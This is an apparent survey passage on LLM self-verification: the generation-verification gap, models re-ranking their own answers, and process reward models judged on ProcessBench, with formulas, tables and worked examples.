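A judge can be useful even if judging is no easier than producing, because a model asked repeatedly may give the right answer without giving it most often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on the MATH set of competition problems, majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% accuracy, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reaches 98%. Kwok and colleagues found that systems on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2 had solved 98.9% of its tasks at least once.

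Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement an evaluator makes to a generator's average answer. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of answers from generator *f*. Evaluator *g* gives each answer *y* to problem *x* a weight *w*, and the reweighted generator gives that answer with probability

$$f[w_g](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x,y)$$

If *w* is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, reweighting simply discards the rejected answers. The gap is

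$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

A generator that is already right 99% of the time leaves room for a gap of only one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest possible gain and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w_g]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

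Here *J*ₓ is the average quality on problem *x* and *U*ₘₐₓ is the best possible quality.

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time on a problem, and an evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right. The gap is 64 − 40 = 24 points, and the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%. If the evaluator accepted right and wrong answers equally often, 40% of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero.

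In general, if the generator is right with probability *p* and the evaluator accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate φ, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + \varphi(1-p)}$$

This share is higher than *p* whenever τ is higher than φ and *p* is neither 0 nor 1. The evaluator doesn't have to be capable of solving the problem, or even be right more often than the generator. The table keeps the evaluator's acceptance rates at 80% and 30% and changes only the generator.

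| Generator right | Accepted answers right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.3% | 7.3 points | 8% |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

In practice the acceptance rates would change. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when the same evaluator judges a stronger generator's output, and they attribute this to that generator's mistakes being harder to detect.

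More samples do not overcome the evaluator's errors. If the program returns a random accepted answer, and fails when the evaluator accepts none, Iyengar's formula gives a success rate of 32% with one sample, 48% with two and 62% with five. The rate never passes 64%, although coverage is 92% with five samples. With one sample, using the evaluator is worse than returning the answer unchecked, because the evaluator rejects some right answers.

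The calculation also assumes that the generator has some chance of solving each problem. If an average of 40% instead meant that it always solved 40% of the problems and never solved the rest, no evaluator could improve the result by choosing among its answers. Real generators fall between these two cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar puts the actual coverage at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

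In tree search, even a modest gain per step could compound. If a solution needs three good steps in a row and each has a 40% chance, all three succeed about 6% of the time. If each has a 64% chance, all three succeed about 26% of the time. But the evaluator has to recognise good steps before the solution is finished, and whether it can depends on what "good" means.

### Valid steps and promising steps

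A good step may be only valid, or it may also be promising, meaning likely to lead to success. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "viable" for steps that are both valid and promising. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) assigns the two judgements to different trained evaluators, with process reward models judging validity and value models estimating promise. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers use "process reward model" for a model that estimates future success.

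A step can follow correctly from the previous one even when the solution so far is wrong, and the reverse can also happen. In the working "6 × 7 = 48, so 48 − 8 = 40", the second step follows from the first, but the solution is already wrong. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a judge of individual steps would give such a step full marks, while a judge of the whole partial solution would give it zero.

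The promise of a partial solution can mean whether a perfect solver could finish it or how often a particular generator would. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the second meaning and defines promise as the expected future success after taking an action. In this sense, a solvable partial solution still has little promise if the generator rarely finds the remaining steps.

In the Game of 24, judging a step's promise can be much harder than checking its validity. In the earlier puzzle, the step 4 + 9 = 13 left 10, 13 and 13. The step is valid, which the evaluator can check by doing one addition and making sure that the other two numbers are still there.

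To judge whether a step that leaves 10, 13 and 13 is promising, the model has to find out whether those numbers can make 24. Combining 10 with one of the 13s gives 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10, with the other 13 left over. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, with the 10 left over. Each of these ten pairs has up to six possible results, none of which is 24. The model can't rule out 24 from the size of the numbers alone, since 10 + 13 = 23 and 13 + 13 = 26 both come close.

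Confirming that a state is promising can be quicker than showing that it is hopeless. The numbers 4, 4 and 10 can make 24, as (10 − 4) × 4 shows, but finding that expression means solving the rest of the puzzle. Showing that a state is hopeless means ruling out every continuation, unless there is a shortcut. For example, 1, 2 and 3 can be ruled out because they make at most 9.

Judging perfectly whether a step is promising can't be much easier than solving the puzzle, because a program could solve the puzzle with a few dozen such judgements. Chen and colleagues count 48 possible first steps and 24 second steps, and the same way of counting gives 8 third steps. The program could judge each first step until it found a promising one, then do the same for the second and third steps. It would need at most 48 + 24 + 8 = 80 judgements, while a program that could only check finished solutions might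 have to test all 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences.

A tree search can work with imperfect judgements, and a model may have learned to recognise promising steps without working out each continuation. Judging a step also gets easier towards the end, when less of the problem remains. With two numbers left in the Game of 24, there are at most six results to try. The first step is the hardest to judge, and most of GPT-4's chains also went wrong there in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

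The distinction matters less in tasks where a valid step cannot rule out success. Each step in the Game of 24 uses up numbers, so a valid step can make 24 unreachable, but adding a true statement to a mathematical proof doesn't make the theorem any less provable. An evaluator that checks only validity can keep a proof free of errors, though it can't identify which true statements are worth pursuing.

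### What models learn from text

These arguments concern the task, but a model's training could still make it better at producing steps than at judging them. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is closer to writing an answer than to evaluating one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the models they tested were rarely better at choosing among their own answers than at giving one. West and colleagues' "Generative AI Paradox" experiments had raised a similar doubt in 2023.

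To test the explanation, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two models whose initial training included filling in missing passages. On trivia questions, choosing among their own answers raised the models' accuracy by 5.8 and 4.2 points respectively, while the other models lost about one point on average. On school mathematics, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.5 points. The Flan models also differ from the others in their training data, so the researchers warn against firm conclusions about the cause.

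Davidson and colleagues found evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight models from four open families on sentences that stated them. The training included no questions or true-or-false judgements, yet the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points, the models verified facts at well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers.

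Song and colleagues found that judging gave almost no gain on trivia questions, but their models judged their own answers. In the main experiments by Davidson and colleagues, the wrong answers came from outside the model, which may have made them easier to reject. Recalling a single fact also doesn't require working anything out, unlike most reasoning steps.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on new versions of the facts. The models then produced the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old ones. If a model accepts an answer mainly because it is familiar, it may also accept a common mistake in a reasoning step.

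## Do models judge their own answers better than they produce them?

Most tests of this question use complete answers, because an answer key can show whether the model judged them correctly. A typical test samples several answers from a model, has the same model pick one, and compares the accuracy of its picks with that of randomly chosen answers. The first results, from 2022, were encouraging. In later, more careful tests, a model's own judgement added a few percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics, almost nothing on trivia, and a lot on some puzzles.

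### Early evidence in favour

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models, trained only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, put it below the question in a new prompt, and asked the model whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True), is an early form of the "Yes" score.

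The tasks included arithmetic, trivia, GSM8K and short programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that, as models get larger, they seem to improve faster at judging than at answering, which fits the intuition that verifying an answer is often easier than producing one.

The scores depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, so answers with a score of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with GSM8K solutions and code. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reviews later research on model confidence, which also found that reliability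 depends strongly on the prompt and on how the program extracts the score.

Two other findings matter for search. Models of every size distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately when a smaller model had written the answers. Accuracy fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can therefore rank a list of answers sensibly without recognising that every answer is wrong.

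The accuracy of accepted answers can also make an evaluator look more useful than it is. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If an evaluator accepts every answer to the easy questions and rejects every answer to the hard ones, the accepted answers are 90% accurate, compared with 50% for all answers. But the evaluator gives every answer to the same question the same verdict, so it cannot help choose between them.

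Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. The model wrote two answers and chose one, and they measured how much better the chosen answer was than a single sample. If a model is right with probability *p*, and picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability *a*, the gain is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a - p = p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

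A perfect judge gains 25 points when *p* is 50%, but only 9 when *p* is 90%.

The tasks were summarising passages, adding six-digit numbers, satisfying logical formulas, alphabetising words and answering reading questions. Choosing among its own answers consistently helped a model, except on tasks it could not do at all. However, Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge answers as well as write them, so the result may not apply to a model that is only prompted to evaluate.

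Saunders and colleagues also tried choosing the answer that the model criticised less severely in writing. This worked worse than choosing by the model's scores for summaries and logical formulas, but better for addition and reading questions. On the first two tasks, the scores reflected flaws that the model did not mention in its written criticisms. They warn that the scores for summaries might partly reflect writing style, which can reveal who wrote the training examples.

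### Comparing models with people

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a model that writes good answers must also understand them. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summarisation and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response, which paid crowd workers then assessed. In the other, it chose the correct response from a list. To compare the models with humans, crowd workers also chose responses from a list and assessed the human-written responses that came with each set.

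On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on seven sets both models did. The difficulty of the wrong options made a large difference. When choosing summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% if they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both conditions.

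GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

These comparisons measure models against people, so the results do not mean that models choose answers less accurately than they write them. In a parallel test with images, which used separate models for generating and choosing, accuracy was higher at choosing. People also wrote the correct options in the language tasks, whereas in re-ranking a model has to choose among its own answers.

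### Choosing from the model's own samples

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a test closer to re-ranking. The model first answered each question several times at a temperature of 0.7, and one of these answers, picked at random, gave the generation score. The model was then given all the answers in one prompt, with a few worked examples, and asked to choose the best. Its choice gave the discrimination score. Both scores have the same upper and lower limits because they draw on the same answers.

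The test covered fourteen models, from Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to GPT-4-turbo. The tasks were GSM8K, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). In 54 of 56 tests, letting a model choose among its own answers was not significantly better, statistically, than picking one at random. Both exceptions were on trivia, where the base LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1.

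There could be a small benefit even when a result is not statistically significant. LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, with a p-value of 0.12 on 1,319 questions, so a real gain of that size could easily go undetected. On GSM8K, seven models gained, six lost and one stayed the same.

A few models also account for the negative averages. The mean change on GSM8K was −0.76 points, but +0.3 without the three LLaMA-2 chat models. On trivia, the mean change was −0.99 points, largely because the smallest LLaMA-2 base model fell from 37.1% to 20.2%; without that model, the mean was +0.2. The strongest models, including LLaMA-3 70B and GPT-4-turbo, had small gains on nearly every task.

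The scoring slightly disadvantaged choosing between answers. If the model didn't reply with the number of an answer, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst answer on the list. They report that such replies often made up less than 5% of the total, but a few per cent is enough to hide a gain of about a point.

They also tested several explanations for the weak results. Adding reasoning to the worked examples barely helped, and having the model score each answer separately made little difference. Making the wrong answers easier to spot did help. On GSM8K, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 improved the result for every model tested. Substituting unrelated answers did the same on trivia.

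The Flan models also gained more than the others on TruthfulQA, by 6.0 and 4.8 points, but the cause is as uncertain as it is for their trivia gains.

### Judging one answer at a time

In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues found more consistent gains on the same mathematics test. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge each answer separately, and compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all 128. The table compares some of their results with those of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, showing the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, for models in both studies.

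| Model | Base version, choosing from a list | Instruction-tuned version, choosing from a list | Base version, judging answers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | +2.2 | −5.9 | +4.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | −3.6 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | +1.1 | +0.6 | +3.9 |

The first two columns come from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from Song and colleagues, whose evaluator wrote a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. The two studies' results differ by only a few points for most of the base models. They seem further apart because one study tests whether a gain is statistically significant and the other reports its size.

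Judging answers separately avoids a long prompt that mixes several solutions. But some of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which improves accuracy without any judgement of the mathematics. The evaluator's prompt included an instruction to reject any solution that lacked the phrase "The answer is", and Song and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that some of their models often failed to give answers in the required format.

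The results also depended on how the model was asked to judge. Scoring answers by the probability the model gave to "Correct", without a written justification, raised accuracy by 7.4 points for Qwen-1.5 7B but lowered it by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. Written verdicts raised accuracy by 4.1 and 1.8 points for those two models, and they helped every medium-sized and large model. When asked for a rating from 1 to 10, the models whose ratings Song and colleagues plotted gave 10 more often than any other score.

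The methods also made partly different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three methods alone gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

The gains nearly vanished on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of a set of real search queries correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than half a percentage point. No model gained as much as one point on this test. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

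The largest gains were on Sudoku, but only in a few big models. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, and Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points from a starting accuracy of 1.7%. Llama-3 70B, which is the same size and from the same developer, got slightly worse.

Song and colleagues also paired generators with evaluators of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the same generator, a larger evaluator produced a larger gain. But a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect, so using a larger model to judge its own answers improves the evaluator while making its task harder.

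### What instruction tuning changes

Song and colleagues used base models for their main tests so that later training would not affect the results. Search programs usually use instruction-tuned models, and the evidence on whether instruction tuning improves judgement is mixed.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning had opposite effects in two model families. They had expected it to help models choose among their own answers, because instruction datasets contain many classification tasks that resemble choosing an answer. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model chose among its answers, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 44.0% to 46.2%, but the chat version's fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Tripling the number of worked examples reduced the chat model's loss only from 5.9 to 3.9 points. In the newer LLaMA-3 family, instruction tuning turned the 8-billion-parameter model's loss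 from choosing into a small gain.

The LLaMA-2 losses may come more from choosing from a list than from instruction tuning in general. When Song and colleagues had the LLaMA-2 chat models judge each answer separately on the same test, the relative gain rose with model size, whereas in the list experiment the larger chat models lost more. In two Qwen families, however, the instruction-tuned models showed no steady trend with size. Song and colleagues suggest that extra training makes such results harder to interpret. Some recent models have already learned from their own filtered answers, which could leave less to gain from filtering again.

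On Sudoku, instruction tuning seems to have helped Qwen-2 72B gain more from judging its own answers. The tuned version solved slightly fewer puzzles than the base model, 8.2% against 8.8%, but it gained 23 points from self-judging, while the base model gained 17. Both 7-billion-parameter versions gained almost nothing.

Training on human preferences can also distort the probabilities that some scoring methods use. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model with this training appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 when calculating its probabilities largely fixed the problem. With two possible answers, this correction would turn 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. The order stays the same, so re-ranking would still return the same answer. The correction does matter in a search that discards everything below 0.8 or multiplies scores along a branch.

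### Accepting right answers and detecting wrong ones

An average gain does not show whether an evaluator tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured these two errors separately in GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned. Each model solved about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judged its own solutions and those of the other models, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

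Most evaluators accepted correct answers more than 70% of the time, and more often when the answers came from strong generators. How often they rejected wrong answers depended much more on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

The effect on re-ranking is large. Suppose two generators are each right half the time, and the evaluator accepts 95% of right answers from both. If it rejects 68% of the first generator's wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts from that generator are right. If it rejects only 17% of the second generator's wrong answers, 53% of those it accepts are right, barely better than the 50% without the evaluator.

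Weak generators often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving an answer. Zhou and colleagues analyzed nearly 99,000 wrong answers automatically and confirmed that such surface errors became rarer as generators improved. A strong generator's wrong solution is more likely to be consistent throughout, with an early oversight, such as a missed case, carried through to the end.

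An evaluator can help most when the generator is fairly weak. On one set of moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Evaluators rejected more right answers on harder problems, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the increase in false rejections to evaluators solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems, an evaluator's own solution is often wrong, so it rejects a right answer that doesn't match. In the hardest group, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained an incorrect solution of its own.

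This habit can make an evaluator worse than a coin toss. On a question with three options, an evaluator whose own solution is always wrong rejects every right answer. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of them, so its average success rate across right and wrong answers is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found success rates below 50% on hard verbal reasoning problems, where some questions have only three options.

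Solving ability and judging ability had a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the better solvers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

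Training results also suggest that the two abilities overlap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to check their own mathematics solutions and found that they also became better at solving problems. One model averaged 21.7% across six sets of problems, compared with 20.2% when the same model was trained to produce solutions.

### Reasoning models

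Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can check an answer at length before judging it. This should help them catch subtle errors. These evaluators caught more wrong answers as problems got easier, which the ordinary models had not done consistently, but they still caught fewer wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones.

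These models appear to judge answers better when they compare them in pairs than when they score them one by one. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares its own solutions, concentrating on pairs with similar scores. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the method reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Comparing random pairs with the same budget reached 72.5%, so part of the benefit comes from focusing on pairs whose ranking is in doubt.

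The same work added self-judgement to a procedure in which the model repeatedly merges several of its solutions into new ones. On problems from the 2025 AIME, comparing solutions in pairs made the procedure improve faster. Scoring solutions one at a time made it improve more slowly than with no judgement, counting the time spent on scoring.

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models and found that more reasoning effort barely changed how well the models produced or verified facts overall. It did make the GPT models more likely to accept statements, both true and false, and it reduced the Gemini models' bias towards accepting them.

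### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare the evaluator with different baselines. A random sample is a weak baseline, since a majority vote over several answers also requires no judging. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared the model's own choice among its answers with the majority vote, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 150 GSM8K questions, the two differed 30, 17 and 8 times respectively. When exactly one was right, it was the model's choice in only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases.

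The last figure is one case out of five, so it is weak evidence by itself, but results on harder mathematics were also below 50% at every size. Judging came closer to voting in the larger models because the two methods agreed more often. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a similar problem in a newer and much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On all seven benchmarks, having the model judge its own answers did worse than choosing the answer that other models agreed on.

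How well a model's own confidence picks out right answers depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used confidence to select one of 32 samples, counting only problems with both right and wrong samples. On Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, the selected sample was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a random choice. On GSM8K, it was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a random choice. Even on Countdown, confidence was only slightly better than a majority vote (75.3%). An evaluator trained for the task reached 96.9%, so there was plenty of room for better judgement.

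One study found that models were no better at verifying factual answers than at producing them, while another found a clear advantage for verifying. The source of the wrong answers explains only part of this difference. Davidson and colleagues found that the advantage also depends on how much people have written about a subject, and that it was largest at intermediate levels of coverage. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts, and with a lot they could do both.

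These 2026 models still had trouble with plausible wrong answers. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week, they rejected a random top-ten song more often than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later.

Accuracy figures for producing and judging are also hard to compare directly. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when producing a score and 84% of the time, on average, when judging one. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no basketball scores. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect record as 100%, the 84% for judging becomes 68%, and its lead over producing shrinks from 34 points to 18.

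An evaluator can also have high accuracy because most of the answers it judges are correct. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma models with 4 and 27 billion parameters agreed with the verdicts of a stronger model, which had the answer key, on 85.0% and 91.7% of 60 MATH questions. If nine out of ten answers in such a test were correct, an evaluator that accepted every answer would score 90%.

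A model's room for improvement also affects the results and can reverse a ranking. With written verdicts on GSM8K, LLaMA-2 70B gained 4.0 points and the stronger Qwen-2 72B gained 2.5, but Qwen-2 72B gained more as a share of the possible improvement on each question (20% against 14%). In the tests by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo already answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

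When the evaluator is a different model from the generator, a gain may come from the evaluator being better at the task. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, points out that the usual comparison with a single sample or a majority vote does not separate the benefit of selecting from the evaluator's own skill at solving the problem. An evaluator that can solve the problem may recognise the right answer only because it matches the answer the evaluator would give. This shortcut is much less useful for an unfinished solution, which has no final answer to compare.

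## Judging a solution that is not finished

An evaluator in a tree search has no final answer to check, and a mistake can be hard to spot when the generator makes it. Take the problem "Ana is four years older than Ben. In three years their ages will add up to 40. How old is Ben?" A generator that writes *a* + *b* + 3 = 40 has added three years for only one of the two people. Correct algebra from there makes Ben 16½. That odd age gives a reader reason to look for a mistake, but an evaluator scoring the first step has only a plausible equation to go on.

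Most tests of step evaluators measure validity rather than promise, because experts can usually agree on which step is wrong, while promise depends on who will finish the solution.

### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that many later studies of step evaluators use. The evaluator reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and must give the number of the first wrong step or say that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong result should be called correct.

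The test has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues began with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, and had a language model re-divide the solutions into steps of similar size. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues left out the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching verdicts, so the test may lack some of the hardest cases.

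The annotators only had to check solutions, but they were slower and less accurate when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which an evaluator in a search does not have.

Solutions with a correct final answer often contained a wrong step. The share that did was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

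The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator identifies the right step, and *b* is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. An evaluator that passes everything scores zero. One small coding model came close on GSM8K. It passed every flawless solution but located only 7.7% of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3.

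| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
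| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, trained | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, trained on outcomes | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| GPRM-14B, trained (2026) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

All rows but the last are from December 2024. At that time, the best prompted models beat every trained process reward model, including one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels. However, the small prompted model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged only 5.1. The large instruction-tuned models mostly let errors through. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90.9% of error-free solutions but located only 36.6% of the errors, while the reasoning model o1-mini accepted 91.7% and located 74.8%.

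Math-Shepherd's training labels partly explain its low score. They estimate how often completions from a step reach the right answer, so the evaluator learned to predict a step's promise, whereas ProcessBench tests whether it can judge a step's validity. Zheng and colleagues also point out that such labels depend on the model that writes the completions, and that they are wrong when faulty steps still lead to right answers.

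A score for promise can still help find errors, since promise should fall at a wrong step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a method that classifies each step by how much a reward model's score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of this one. The method will mislead when promise falls for another reason, as it does after the valid step 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24.

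Trained evaluators have improved since 2024. The last row of the table comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trains an evaluator to write an analysis of each step before judging it. Human labels still help with this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model with extra large-scale step supervision did best overall in its comparison, while one trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1.

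o1-mini still has the highest score, 87.9, in the November 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues. But the comparison includes no newer general reasoning model, so the best prompted models available in late 2026 may score higher.

The test also gives prompted models an advantage they would not have in a search. They read the whole solution, including its ending, before naming the first wrong step, whereas an ordinary process reward model scores each step from the text up to that point. Zheng and colleagues attribute the prompted models' lead to the reasoning those models write before answering, but seeing how the solution turned out may also have helped.

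### How much the later steps reveal

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error enters from the step where it becomes visible. Its method checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the outgoing check tests whether the next step can build on it. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one is suspicious, although the error may be in the next step instead.

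They prove that no rule using only incoming checks can always find the earliest step at which either check fails, because two solutions can have identical results on the incoming checks and different results on the outgoing ones. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't show how often such cases occur. Looking one step ahead may not be enough either. In the age problem, *a* + *b* = 37 follows properly from the faulty equation, and nothing looks odd until Ben's age comes out as a fraction.

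Their method, PRO, needs no training. It prompts an instruction-tuned model for both checks, looks more closely wherever the checks disagree, and lists at most five suspect steps. It then rewrites each suspect step to see whether the inconsistency goes away. Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks each step in order, using only what came before it. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the evaluator, PRO's advantage grew with the length of the reasoning.

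| Problem size | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where solutions average about five steps, PRO and GoV performed nearly equally. PRO's F1, calculated from the reported accuracies, was between 0.2 points lower and 1.1 points higher than GoV's, depending on the model. Errors in short school problems apparently become noticeable within a few steps.

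Medical reasoning was much harder to judge. Wang and colleagues inserted errors into some of 450 written chains of medical reasoning. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct read each chain once, it passed 98.7% of the sound ones but located only 17.8% of the errors. With PRO, the same model located 40.0% of the errors but passed only 71.1% of the sound chains.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on ProcessBench. Their evaluator reads the later steps as well as its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Without the later steps, the 4-billion-parameter version's F1 fell from 72.3 to 56.3. In a separate breakdown, an evaluator marked the wrong step as the error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. Some of the fall in F1 might come from removing text that the model was trained to expect, rather than from losing useful information.

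They attribute many of the misplaced verdicts to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until a later step uses them. In a search, an evaluator may discard such a step before the generator can use it. The newest step is also the one a search most needs to score, and nothing follows it yet.

### Scores from the steps so far

The baseline in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* is close to what a simple tree search would use. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer "+" or "−" after each step, without an explanation and without seeing any later step. If *p*ₜ⁺ and *p*ₜ⁻ are the probabilities of the two answers after step *t*, the score for a first error at step *j* is

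$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

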